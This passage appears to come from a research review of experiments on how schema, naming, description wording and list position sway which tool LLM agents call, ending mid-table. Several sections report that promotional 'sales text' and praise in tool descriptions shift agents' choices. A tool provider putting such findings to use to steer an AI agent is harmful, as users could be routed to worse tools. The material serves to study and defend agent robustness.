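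### Schema edits had the largest effects

The main results come from the lists of three tools. For each field, they cover 30 combinations of model and task, counting the pull request task twice because its requests name the repository in two ways. An estimate is clear of zero if its 95% interval excludes zero.

| Field | Estimates clear of zero | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 | 22 for the common version, 1 against |
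| Description | 21 of 30 | all for the fuller version |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 17 for the common version, 2 against |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | all for the common version |

Some rows have fewer than 30 estimates because the method can't give a finite number when a model's choices are too one-sided. In both cases where the schema estimate is missing, the model picked a tool with the common schema in every trial.

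The common schema did better in 28 of the 30 combinations, so its effect was more consistent than the count of 23 suggests. Of the five estimates that are not clearly different from zero, four are very large, between 11 and 20, but have very wide intervals. The intervals are wide because the model almost never picked the less common version, so the data can't show whether its preference is a thousand to one or a million to one. These estimates are good evidence of a strong preference, but not of its exact size. The fifth estimate, for DeepSeek on the order task, shows no clear preference.

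Among the estimates distinguishable from zero, the median size was 3.82 for schemas and 1.48 for server names. If one tool in a list of three has the common version and position has no effect, these sizes correspond to that tool being chosen 96% and 69% of the time, respectively.

The schema effect also appeared with five tools, in both tasks for which Li and colleagues report five-tool results. With only two tools, models often chose the first one listed regardless of the other text, and schemas were the main exception. GPT-5.4 mini still picked the order tool with separate fields in 97% of trials and Claude in 76%, but Gemini picked it in only 44%.

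In another test, two email tools differed in all four fields at once. The schema had the largest effect for four of the five models, though Claude's estimates were imprecise. Qwen responded more to the description.

#### Names

The tool names in these experiments were close alternatives, such as `send_email` and `send_gmail`, or `create_issue` and `create_github_issue`. Both names in each pair make the tool's job clear, so the small effects are perhaps unsurprising. Vague or misleading names might matter much more, but the experiments didn't include any.

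Server names had an effect more often, but a provider would have struggled to predict its direction. In the issue task, tools came from either `github-server` or `pygithub-server`. GPT-5.4 mini picked a tool from `github-server` in at least 95% of trials. Gemini did so in 3% of trials when one of the three tools came from that server and in 21% when two did. In the weather task, GPT-5.4 mini even leaned towards `utility-server` over `weather-server`.

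#### Descriptions

Fuller descriptions may help less when the schema is already clear. When Li and colleagues varied the description, every tool had the less common schema. In the email task, the fuller description explained that `recipient_id` was the "Recipient email address", which cleared up a confusing name. In the issue task, it listed the fields that `params_dict` left out.

Fuller descriptions also helped less when most tools had them. In the email task, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini and DeepSeek were more likely to choose a tool with a fuller description when fewer than half the tools had one. This effect disappeared when more than half did, and Gemini became more likely to choose a tool with a brief description. Gemini's overall estimate of 0.55 for three tools combines 3.50 when fewer than half had fuller descriptions with −1.83 when more than half did.

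This violates the conditional logit's assumption that a description has the same advantage whatever the competing descriptions are. Part of the advantage may come simply from standing out.

### Renaming one parameter

The schema variants for email changed two parameter names, so Li and colleagues ran further tests that changed only one. They gave the models two email tools without field descriptions, one with the parameters `to`, `subject` and `body` and the other with one of these renamed. If the models had no preference, the renamed tool would get 50% of the calls.

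| Change | Share of the renamed tool across the five models |
|---|---|
| `to` becomes `recipient_id` | 1% to 10% |
| `to` becomes `receiver` | 35% to 51% |
| `body` becomes `text` | 46% to 55% |

The order of the list cannot explain a drop as large as the one for `recipient_id`. Each tool came first in half the trials, so a tool that received 10% of all calls was chosen in at most 20% of the trials in which it came first. The shares near 50% are harder to interpret because they could hide a preference for the first tool, but they do show that `receiver` and `text` did not cause a drop like the one for `recipient_id`.

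The tool with the `receiver` parameter stayed competitive even though the word "receiver" appears in none of the requests, so the models weren't just matching words in the request to words in the schema. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` signals an identifier instead of an email address, while `receiver` still describes the person who gets the email.

They then added the same field descriptions to both tools, and the original tool's share fell from between 90% and 99% to between 50% and 60%. The other tool still used the unfamiliar name `recipient_id`, but its description now made clear what belonged in the field. This makes it unlikely that the models had avoided `recipient_id` only because the name is less common. This is an inference from the models' choices, since the researchers didn't examine how the models made them.

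*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can call a tool that does the wrong job because the details in the request fit its parameters. The researchers gave five small open models a single tool that could not serve the request, so any call was a mistake. In one example, the user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the tool checks games for the Nintendo Switch. Its parameters, `game_title` and `region`, still match the details in the request.

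The models called such tools in 11% to 42% of cases. When the researchers paired requests with random tools, whose parameters usually didn't fit, the rate was below 0.2%. They also tested replacing one fitting parameter with one not mentioned in the request, for example `region` with `include_dlc` (whether to include add-on content). Calls to the wrong tool fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for Watt-Tool-8B.

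These models were much smaller than those in the email tests, and their error rates may not carry over to larger ones, but the results are consistent with those tests. If the user has given an email address and the tool seems to require an ID, the request no longer matches the schema.

### Separate fields and the wording of the request

In the issue task, the models picked a tool with separate parameters in 93% to 100% of trials. The other tool's schema had only a `params_dict` with nothing listed inside it, so a model would have had to guess that the tool needed a repository and a title. Li and colleagues describe the result as a preference for separate fields over grouped ones, but the schemas also differed in how much information they gave.

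The order task is a fairer test of grouping because both schemas listed the same three fields. Four models favoured the separate fields, and DeepSeek had no clear preference. Adding field descriptions to the grouped version made some models more likely to choose it and others less likely. The preference for separate fields seems common but not universal, and the very strong result in the issue task may be partly due to a missing list of fields.

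The pull request task shows that the best schema can depend on how the user writes. Half the requests named the repository "web-dashboard" and the organisation "cedar-labs" separately, and the other half gave both as a single path, "cedar-labs/web-dashboard". One schema had separate `owner` and `repo` parameters, and the other had a single `repository` parameter. The table converts the estimates for lists of three tools into odds.

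| Model | Odds for separate fields, details given separately | Odds for separate fields, details given as a path |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 237 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 424 to 1 | 1 to 2.7 |

Every model's preference for separate fields weakened when the request contained a path, and Qwen's reversed. This again fits the idea that models tend to choose tools whose parameters match the request. A provider who merges two fields into one could therefore lose calls from some users and keep or gain them from others, depending on how those users phrase their requests.

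### A request that only one tool can meet

In the experiments so far, even the less popular tool could do what the user asked. Li and colleagues also tested a case where the choice of tool mattered. They added an optional `cc` field, for sending a copy to someone else, to one of two email tools. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models picked this tool in 45% to 63% of trials. When the user asked to copy someone in, all five models picked it in every valid trial and filled in the address correctly, even when it was listed second.

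The researchers then renamed `to` as `recipient_id` in the tool with the `cc` field. Gemini and Qwen still picked that tool whenever the user asked for a copy. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude and DeepSeek picked it in only 53% to 67% of those trials, and otherwise picked the tool that couldn't send copies. The new parameter name therefore sometimes led these three models to choose a tool that couldn't do everything the user had asked for, even though the other tool could.

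Each trial ended with the model's first call, and no tool ran. An agent might have gone on to email the second person separately, or might have tried the other tool if the first had returned an error. These tests can't measure how often an agent would recover in these ways.

Longer interactions could also strengthen a preference. According to *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions*, models tend to reuse the tools they chose earlier, even after other exchanges with the user, and this can lead them to pick a wrong tool later. If so, an edit that affects the first choice in a conversation may also affect several later ones.

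### Why the two studies rank the fields differently

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two groups changed different parts of the parameters. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled only the field descriptions, not the parameter names or structure. Li and colleagues changed the names and structure, usually with no field descriptions present. The smallest effect in one study and the largest in the other therefore concern different parts of the definition. The results that do overlap are fairly easy to reconcile. Field descriptions made a large difference when they explained `recipient_id`, but they may add little when a parameter's name is already clear, which would explain a small average effect across 50 real tools.

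The edits to descriptions also differed in severity. Replacing a weather tool's description with random characters removes the main statement of what the tool does, whereas Li and colleagues' shorter description, "Send a new email.", still states the tool's function. Scrambling measures how much a model relies on having a description at all, while a choice between two sensible descriptions measures how much the wording matters once the function is clear. A model can rely heavily on a field that providers could still reword in many ways without harm.

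The studies also differ in other ways, and the data can't separate their effects. The models in BiasBusters were older and wrote out some reasoning before each call. Its tools also came from different providers and already differed in many ways, so an edit could add to or offset an existing advantage. Li and colleagues' tools were the same apart from the field under test. Running both kinds of edit on the same tools and models would show how much each difference contributes.

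The experiments with plausible variants are the better guide to the effect of routine maintenance, because providers rename parameters, regroup them and add explanations far more often than they replace a description with random characters. The same experiments also suggest that a provider who has to use a name like `recipient_id` can take the easy precaution of adding a field description that says it takes an email address.

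## Experiments on the order of the tool list

The experiments on descriptions, names and parameters listed the tools in several orders so that position would not distort the results. The same trials also show the effect of position itself, which often matters more than a new name or a better description when two tools do the same job.

### How to separate a tool's place from its text

The most direct test is to list the same tool twice with identical definitions. If a model calls one copy more often than the other, the difference can only come from their positions in the list.

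The copies need different names because a call has to name one tool. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, an earlier version of their paper on reworded descriptions, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) added 1 and 2 to the names of the tools in each pair. If the copy listed first always had the 1, any preference for it could partly be a preference for that name. To avoid this, they ran every pair in both orders, so that each name came first equally often.

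When the tools in a list differ, an experiment needs to rotate them to test the effect of order. Suppose a list has three email tools in the order A, B, C. Moving the first tool to the end gives B, C, A, and doing so again gives C, A, B. The table shows which tool each of three hypothetical models would call in each order.

| Order | Always takes the first tool | Always takes B | Takes B unless it is last, otherwise the first tool |
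|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | B |
| B, C, A | B | B | B |
| C, A, B | C | B | C |

The model that always takes the first tool gives every call to the first place but a third of its calls to each tool, so its preference shows in the shares of the places and not in those of the tools. The model that always takes B gives every call to B and a third of its calls to each place, so its preference shows only in the shares of the tools. The last model has both kinds of preference. Two thirds of its calls go to B and one third to C, while two thirds go to the tool in first place and one third to the tool in second place.

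Blankenstein and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps from an even split. They apply it to places in the list as well as to tools. For the last model, the places' shares differ from an even third by 1/3, 0 and 1/3, so the distance is 1/3. The model that always takes the first tool has a distance of 2/3, the maximum for three places, and the one that always takes B has a distance of 0.

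Rotating a list of three tools covers only three of the six possible orders. B comes directly after A in two of them and never directly after C, so rotation could miss an effect of neighbouring tools. Blankenstein and colleagues checked this for GPT-3.5-turbo by comparing rotated lists with randomly ordered ones. No tool's share differed by more than about ten percentage points, and some of that difference could be noise.

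The conditional logit that Li and colleagues fitted estimates the two preferences together, which can be done by hand when there are only two tools. If β is the advantage a tool gets from its text and γ is the advantage of being listed first, the log-odds of choosing the tool are β + γ when it comes first and β − γ when it comes second. In Wang's study, GPT-5.4-nano picked an unpraised tool in 76% of trials when it came first and 29% when it came second. These shares correspond to log-odds of 1.15 and −0.90, so β is about 0.1 (half their sum) and γ is about 1.0 (half their difference). The text gave the tool almost no advantage, while being listed first multiplied its odds by about 2.8.

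This method fails when a model always picks the first tool, because position then hides any weak preference based on the text. In the email task with two tools, Li and colleagues' estimates for server names and descriptions were exactly zero for Claude and Qwen, but this doesn't show that the models ignored the text.

### How strongly models favour a place

Faghih and colleagues found that when the tool list contained two identical copies of a tool, GPT-4.1 called the first correctly in 80.2% of test cases and the second in 13.6%. It called at least one correctly in 81.0%, so it must have called both correctly in 12.8% and only the second in 0.8%. Qwen2.5-7B called the first correctly in 76.7% of cases and never called the second correctly.

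Wang found a similar preference in two newer models. When two tools had identical listings, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini both called the first about 86% of the time and the second about 14%, a gap of about 72 percentage points. On the domains he had held out, the gap was 65 points for nano but only 35 for mini, so the size of the effect depends on the kind of tool.

The preference was also common with five real services in the list, but it varied more between models. The table gives the average distances from an even split that Blankenstein and colleagues measured, both for positions in the list and for tools. The largest possible distance is 0.8.

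| Model | Places | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.17 | 0.33 |

If all of the excess over an even share of 20% went to the first position in the list, DeepSeek's score would mean that the first tool got 70% of the calls, and Qwen3's would mean that it got 37%. DeepSeek had the weakest preference for particular tools and the strongest for particular positions. Similarly, position usually mattered a lot in groups of tools where a model had no clear favourite and little in groups where it had one.

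Li and colleagues tested nearly identical tools and found that position in the list often determined which one a model chose. When two tools for placing a customer's order differed only in server name or only in tool name, all five models chose the first in 92% to 100% of trials. Claude chose the first in every trial even when one description was fuller. When three tools for creating a GitHub issue differed only in tool name, four of the five models chose the first in 79% to 96% of trials, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

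#### The second place

Models differ in which position they prefer. In Wang's exploratory experiments, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and the two GPT-5.4 models chose the first of two neutral listings in 80% to 97% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 21%.

Li and colleagues tested the same Claude model and found a strong preference for the first tool. They let the model decide whether to call a tool and kept the default temperature, whereas Wang required a tool call and set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from the model's output. The tools and requests also differed, and Claude's preference varied between domains even within Wang's experiments. Nobody has tested which of these differences reversed the preference, so it would be unwise to assume that a model always favours the same position in the list.

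Claude's preference for the second place probably also made it look more resistant to sales text than it was. It chose the sales-heavy tool in 68% of trials overall, but it chose the second tool in 74% of the same trials, and choosing by position pulls both tools' shares towards 50%. In the two domains where Claude had little preference for either place, it chose the sales-heavy tool in 89% of trials, though this figure may be too high because Wang selected those domains after seeing the data.

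### When the difference between tools outweighs their order

In Wang's study, order had no effect when one tool covered the wrong region or language, because neither model ever picked that tool. Order also had no effect when one tool requested access to unneeded personal data and neither tool was praised.

An explicit requirement in the request can also remove the effect of position. Li and colleagues gave models two email tools, only one of which had a `cc` field. The models chose the first tool in 81% to 100% of trials when the user didn't ask for a copy, but position made no difference when the user asked for one.

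A strong preference can outweigh position even when both tools could do the job. In the customer-order task, GPT-5.4 mini preferred separate fields so strongly that it took the first tool in only 51% of trials, about what chance would give. Qwen, however, took the first tool every time in the same test. When two email tools differed in all four fields at once, being listed first multiplied a tool's odds of being chosen by 2 to 12 for the four models with precise estimates. For each of those models, the common parameter names had a larger effect than position.

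Praise can also outweigh list order. In a comparison that Wang added after seeing the data, nano picked a tool with stacked praise in 98% of trials when that tool was listed second, but picked a plain tool in only 76% when the plain tool was listed first. Mini picked the praised tool in second place about as often as the plain tool in first place (82% and 86%).

Wang estimates that, with nano, praise multiplied a tool's odds by about 5 in first place and about 130 in second. Statistical models that treat wording and position as separate terms miss this difference because they assume the factor is the same in both places. A provider whose tool is low on the list may therefore gain much more from an edit than one whose tool is at the top, at least with a model like nano.

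#### Order and wrong choices

Order can also cause errors when the model has trouble telling which tool is adequate. In Wang's pairs where the praised tool's numerical limit was too low, nano picked the capable tool in about 85% of trials when it came second and about 13% when it came first, a difference of 71 points. Nano therefore mostly picked the second tool in these pairs, though it favoured the first when the listings were identical.

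Wang's data don't explain the reversal. Praise seems to have strengthened it but was not the only cause, since nano leaned slightly towards the second tool in the capability pairs even without praise. When he removed the praise and put the limit in a separate labelled field, nano's gap narrowed to 20 points and mini's fell from 14 points to zero.

### One right tool among fifteen

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, found that the order of the tool list hardly affected accuracy. They gave small open models a list of 15 tools for different jobs, such as checking the weather or playing a song, with one right tool for each request. They tested five orders (the original, its reverse and three random ones), using the same two requests per tool each time.

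For the instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) with at least 4 billion parameters, accuracy stayed near 100% wherever the right tool was in the list, though it sometimes fell when a tool with a longer name was last. A smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, made more mistakes, but they were spread across the list. With five orders and two requests per tool, each position had only about ten trials per model, so the test could easily miss a small effect.

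The researchers also examined the models' hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They recorded the state just before the model wrote its answer and measured how much of the variation between runs was associated with which tool was correct and how much with that tool's position in the list. Across five models, the tool's identity accounted for 15% to 18% of the variation and its position for 3% to 4%. Identity accounted for 4.3 to 4.9 times as much variation as position.

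This ratio is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. About four fifths of the variation was associated with neither the tool nor its position, and some of the variation associated with the tool may instead reflect the topic of the request. A large difference in hidden states also doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in choices. The ratio does show that a tool's position in the list affected the models' hidden states, even though it rarely changed the answer.

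The near-perfect accuracy is compatible with the strong position effects in the choice experiments, because position, like wording, rarely changes the outcome when one tool is already far more likely to be called. The largest of the precise estimates for the two email tools is that first place multiplies a tool's odds of being called by 12. An effect of that size would give the first of two equivalent tools 92% of the calls but would hardly help a tool that is clearly wrong for the job.

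### What can reorder a real list

The order of an agent's tool list can change unintentionally. If the host puts a new server's tools at the top of the merged list, every existing tool moves down. The MCP specification's advice on stable order doesn't prevent this, because it covers only each server's own list.

A host that searches for relevant tools can reorder them for each request. Blankenstein and colleagues describe a common setup in which a search first selects the tools whose text is most similar to the request. If the host lists the results by similarity, editing a tool's description can change its position in the list as well as how the model interprets it. The tool's position can also change when someone edits a competing tool's description.

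When a tool list is sorted alphabetically, renaming a tool can change its position. For example, `send_email` comes after `gmail_send`, but renaming it `email_send` puts it first. The tool might then get many more calls, even if the new name would have had almost no effect in a fixed list, as in most of the tests by Li and colleagues. To find out whether the name or the position caused the increase, an operator would have to test the new name in the old position.

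Changing the order of equivalent tools could have a large effect. If an agent calls the first of two email tools 92% of the time, swapping their order moves 84% of the calls to the other provider.

None of these researchers measured such changes in a working agent. They set the order themselves, and in the choice experiments the list held only tools that could compete for the same request. A real agent might have two email tools among 20 unrelated ones. In a list of two, the first tool is both at the top and ahead of the other tool, so the two-tool experiments can't show which of these makes the model call it more often. If only the top of the list matters, swapping email tools in third and eighth place might change very little.

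## Accuracy tests when one tool is right and its definition is altered

In accuracy tests, unlike in the choice experiments, each request has one correct call, meaning the right tool with the right arguments. Researchers count how often a model makes that call before and after they edit the definitions.

The correct answer has to change with the tool's definition. If a researcher renames the parameter `to` as `recipient`, the correct call uses `recipient`, and a model that follows the new schema loses no accuracy.

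### Misspelled, reversed and swapped names

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this kind. It used 105 requests covering 568 tools, and altered the names of tools and parameters at four levels of severity. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4, the six tested models on average, and people picked the right tool.

| Level | What changes | GPT-4 | Six models | People |
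|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | nothing | 80% | 70% | 89% |
| Slight | some names gain, lose or swap a few characters | 77% | 65% | 89% |
| Medium | some names run backwards or become random strings | 84% | 66% | 89% |
| Heavy | tools exchange names, or parameters exchange names and new required ones appear | 60% | 52% | 86% |
| Union | one change to tool names and one to parameters, together | 58% | 50% | 86% |

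GPT-4 scored 4 points higher at the medium level than with clean names, a gap that could easily be chance with so few requests, and 20 points lower at the heavy level. A random string gives the model no information about the tool, so it has to rely on the description, which these edits left unchanged, whereas a swapped name points it to the wrong tool. Changing tool names did more harm than changing parameters, which hardly affected the models' choice of tool.

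GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 75% to 59% with slight misspellings but only to 70% at the medium level. Ye and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the GPT models' tendency to correct errors. Presumably the model wrote the tool's name with its usual spelling, which no longer matched any tool.

Getting the whole call right was much harder. GPT-4 did so in 40% of clean cases and 30% of union cases, compared with 74% and 71% for people. Showing GPT-4 two earlier rounds of interaction raised its scores by about 23 points on average, but the scores then varied more between levels.

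These results are mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and no provider would swap its tools' names. Some of the heavy edits also add a required input, which changes the tool's requirements as well as its text.

### Similar tools added to the list

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, argue that edits as severe as those in RoTBench reveal little about real use, because developers usually keep names and descriptions informative. They instead changed either the user's request or the rest of the tool list, and kept the right tool's definition the same.

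They used 200 cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). To lengthen each case's list of tools, they had one language model write related requests and another write a tool for each request. For a question about the most points scored in a single basketball game, an added tool might return career totals. They removed any new tool that did the same job as the original, so each case still had one right answer. The average list grew from 2.7 tools to 5.6.

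Accuracy fell for all nine models, by 1 to 7.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 97.5% to 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 91.5% to 89%, GPT-4o mini from 92.5% to 87% and the small Granite 3.1 8B from 94.5% to 87%. These models were among the best on the leaderboard in January 2025 and are now well over a year old.

Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 23% to 56% of the resulting failures, depending on the model. In one case, a user asked for Manchester United's ranking, and the model called a tool that returned the whole league table. In many others, the model picked the right tool but filled in an argument wrongly, even though that tool's definition had not changed. The longer list therefore seems to affect how models fill in arguments as well as which tools they choose, although each model had only a handful of such failures.

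Rewording the user's request lowered scores more, by 7 to 17.5 points, but mostly because of how answers were scored. For example, when "Miami,Florida" in one request was changed to "Miami,FL", models entered "Miami, FL", which was not on the list of accepted answers. Mismatched argument values like this made up 70% to 90% of the errors. Other tests that compare arguments with a fixed answer can have the same problem.

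Similar tools may reduce accuracy more in longer tasks. In *ToolMATH* (2026), accuracy fell as tasks needed more steps, even when the right tools were available, and closely similar distractor tools made the decline steeper.

### Stale examples, renamed parameters and distractor tools

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tried edits that a provider might plausibly make after an agent is in use:

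- adding examples to a description that still use a parameter's old name, or adding marketing text
- renaming or reordering parameters
- adding distractor tools whose descriptions overlap with that of the right tool

The tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 300 items from DICE-BENCH and 200 from BFCL. In DICE-BENCH, the model has to draw the details of a tool call from a conversation between several people. Most BFCL items are a single direct request. The DICE-BENCH items got mild edits and one distractor, while the BFCL items got stronger edits and three distractors.

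After the edits, the model failed 22 DICE-BENCH items and 45 BFCL items that it had solved with the original definitions. It solved 215 DICE-BENCH items and 116 BFCL items with the edited definitions, so it had solved at most 237 and 161 before. It therefore lost at least 9% of its correct answers on DICE-BENCH and 28% on BFCL. The net drop in accuracy may be smaller, because the model may have solved some items only after the edits.

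#### The loss from each type of edit

The researchers then applied each type of edit separately to the DICE-BENCH items.

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 points (4 items) |
| Parameters only | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 points (2 items) |
| Distractor only | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 points (14 items) |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 points (15 items) |

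They conclude that the distractor caused most of the loss in accuracy, and that operators should watch for growing tool lists more than for minor rewording. The first two losses are indeed hard to tell from chance. The model's score on the unedited items varied by 3 items between runs, and its score on the edited prompts changed by 4 when they were run a second time.

Strict scoring can also shift accuracy by a few points, though the loss from the distractor is larger. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B seemed to improve from 74% to 77.7% after the edits, but the researchers found that 15 of its 23 apparent gains came from formatting differences that had made its original answers count as wrong.

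The design also made it likely that the distractor would have the largest effect. Each DICE-BENCH item originally listed only one tool, so rewording that tool's definition couldn't make the model call a different one. The first two rows therefore mostly measure whether the model still makes a call and fills in the arguments correctly. Adding a distractor gave the model a choice of tools. The results suggest that small edits do little harm when there is no alternative tool, but they don't suggest that a distractor generally matters more than a description.

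The breakdown covers only DICE-BENCH. The model lost twice as many items on BFCL, from a smaller set. The edits there were stronger, and some lists had several tools from the start. It is unknown how much of that loss came from the distractors.

#### Broken calls instead of wrong tools

On nearly all the lost items, the model made an invalid or incomplete call (20 of the 22 on DICE-BENCH and all 45 on BFCL). It left out the tool's name or a required input, or put the arguments in the wrong structure. On the other two, the call was well-formed but contained a wrong value.

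Suppose the email tool's required parameter `to` is renamed `recipient`, but an old example in the tool's description still uses `to`. A model that copies the example puts Kevin's address in `to` and leaves `recipient` empty. A simple check for required inputs catches the mistake.

The distractors' effect is harder to explain. None of the losses was a complete call to a distractor. Such a call would have passed the check, and the model should often have written one if it had simply preferred the distractor. A repair step later fixed 19 of the 22 calls and 33 of the 45. It kept the tool if the model had named one, so few of these calls can have been faulty calls to a distractor. More often the model named no tool or left out required inputs.

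A model that is unsure which tool to use might produce a broken call, but the output limit may also have contributed. The first attempt had a smaller token allowance than the repair attempt, so some calls could have been cut off.

After the same BFCL edits, the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed 38 of the items it had solved before, nearly as many as the 9B model, and Llama 4 Scout failed 11. The accuracy of GPT-4o mini fell only from 86.5% to 84%. The researchers take this as a sign that the edits affect stronger closed models less. However, GPT-4o mini is only one model, from 2024, and the two Qwen results suggest that size alone does little to prevent these failures.

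### Renamed tools on newer models

Few tests of this kind cover current frontier models. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) comes closest. Its seven models include Claude Sonnet 4.6, two DeepSeek V4 models and GPT-5.4 mini, but not the most capable models of autumn 2026.

The researchers used 48 tasks and 16 deterministic tools. They renamed the tools, with new names ranging from readable alternatives to codes that looked internal to a company. They also made descriptions more abstract by removing phrases that matched the requests, and made the names and descriptions of related tools more alike. The table gives the percentage of fully correct calls over all three kinds of edit.

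| Model | Unedited | Light edits | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen-Plus | 100% | 100% | 94% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 99% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 100% | 84% | 73% |

Light edits, such as a readable new name, did not measurably reduce accuracy. Heavy edits reduced it by 15 points on average, but they also removed much of the information that the models needed. Replacing a tool's name with an internal code is a much bigger change than renaming `send_email` as `send_gmail`.

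The three kinds of edit lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Across all severity levels, accuracy was 93% with either new names or abstract descriptions, which implies about 90% with more similar tools. The DICE-BENCH breakdown differs, as one would expect if rewording does more harm when there are other tools to choose from.

The failures also differed. Zheng and colleagues attribute 89% of the failures in their tests to choosing the wrong tool, whereas Qwen3.5-9B mostly wrote broken calls. Their tools include close neighbours, such as one that calculates a route and another that estimates the travel time, so a well-formed call can easily go to the wrong one. The 89% depends partly on their scoring rules, which classified about a third of the failures by an earlier cause instead of a later symptom. But a small follow-up supports their explanation. When they put clear aliases next to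 the altered names, GPT-5.4 mini's score on 30 tasks rose from 21 to 30.

A model can also use the description when a name is uninformative. When Liu and colleagues gave tools opaque names, the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 54% to 27%, but no other model lost more than 3 points. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 3 points, and the 32-billion-parameter one lost none. Qwen3-4B, which is smaller but newer than Qwen2.5-7B, lost only 2 points. For most models, either a clear name or a clear description seems to be enough.

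#### Models trained on a fixed set of tools

Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular use, can make a model depend more on familiar names. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on a fixed set of tools and then changed the tools' definitions. In their hardest test of this kind, a tool kept its familiar name but had a new description with an instruction not to use it. The original model's accuracy was 30 points lower in this test than with the standard tools. After training on examples of correct calls, it was 50 to 68 points lower, depending on the length of training.

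Models trained with reinforcement learning coped better with misleading names and random ones such as `Tool_2A3D`. So did a model whose training examples included altered names, tool errors and tasks it had to refuse. After the longest training run, its gap was only 4 points.

The misleading description changes the tool's stated function as well as its wording, so these gaps don't estimate how much accuracy would drop after an ordinary rename. They do suggest that a new version of a tool is a greater risk for an operator who has fine-tuned a small model on one version than for an operator who uses a general-purpose model.

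### Why these losses are smaller than the shifts in choice experiments

When Li and colleagues renamed `to` as `recipient_id`, the tool's share of calls fell to between 1% and 10%, from an expected 50%. Renaming and reordering parameters on DICE-BENCH lowered accuracy by less than one point. The edits differed, but competition between tools probably explains most of the gap. In the choice experiment, the list also included an equally good email tool, whereas on DICE-BENCH no other tool was available and the model could still make a correct call if it read the new name.

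When an accuracy test does list other tools, the right one starts so far ahead that its odds can fall sharply while accuracy falls much less, as in the earlier arithmetic about distractors. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the seven models made 334 of 336 calls correctly with the unedited definitions, which is odds of 167 to 1. Heavy edits cut those odds by a factor of about 30, to about 5 to 1, but accuracy fell by only 15 points. If the odds of choosing one of two interchangeable tools fell by the same factor, its share would drop from 50% to about 3%. The comparison is very rough, because the 167-to-1 figure rests on just two errors and a correct call needs the right arguments as well as the right tool.

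### Invented edits and single calls

The researchers in these tests wrote the edits themselves or generated them with software or a language model. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared theirs with 11 changelog entries from Notion and Stripe, whose services developers use through APIs. Six entries matched their edits to descriptions or parameters, and three resembled their changes to the tool list. The other two were larger redesigns that their test didn't cover. This suggests that the types of edit are realistic, but 11 entries are too few to show how common each type is or how severe it tends to be.

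Other benchmarks use language models to write the edits. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) includes paraphrased descriptions of tools and parameters. *AgentPerturb* (2026) prompts the model to act as an MCP server maintainer publishing a new version. The model may remove a required field, change a naming convention or add three to six near-duplicate tools. A language model can easily produce many such edits, but they may be tidier or harsher than those of real maintainers.

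A real release may also coincide with other problems, such as vague requests or unreliable results. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of disturbances, three of which included an altered definition. At medium severity, the models succeeded in 45% of cases on average when both disturbances were present, and in 62% when only the harder one was. Testing one edit in otherwise perfect conditions may therefore underestimate the damage.

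The most detailed breakdown by type of edit comes from a model with 9 billion parameters, which often failed to write a complete call. Larger models may rarely fail in that way but still choose a similar tool by mistake, as those in ToolRobustBench did. No one has measured how often the strongest models would make this mistake after an ordinary edit.

Most of these tests also score a single call, whereas an agent may make dozens in one task. If an edit causes 1% of calls to fail, and the agent can't recover from a failure, about 18% of tasks with 20 such calls will fail. An agent that reads error messages and tries again could avoid most of these failures, but only if the failed call produces an error.

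## Success tests on equivalent schemas for the same actions

Most of the accuracy tests so far score a single call after a fairly small edit. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu and colleagues score whole tasks and often rebuild the tools completely without changing what the agent can do with them. The largest losses in task success come from restructurings that few providers would make during routine maintenance, but the experiments also include some milder edits.

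### Nine ways to rewrite the same actions

Liu and colleagues built a simulated environment with 168 functions in 12 domains, such as home heating, calendars and car controls. Their software rewrites the tool definitions with nine operators.

| Operator | What it does to the tools |
|---|---|
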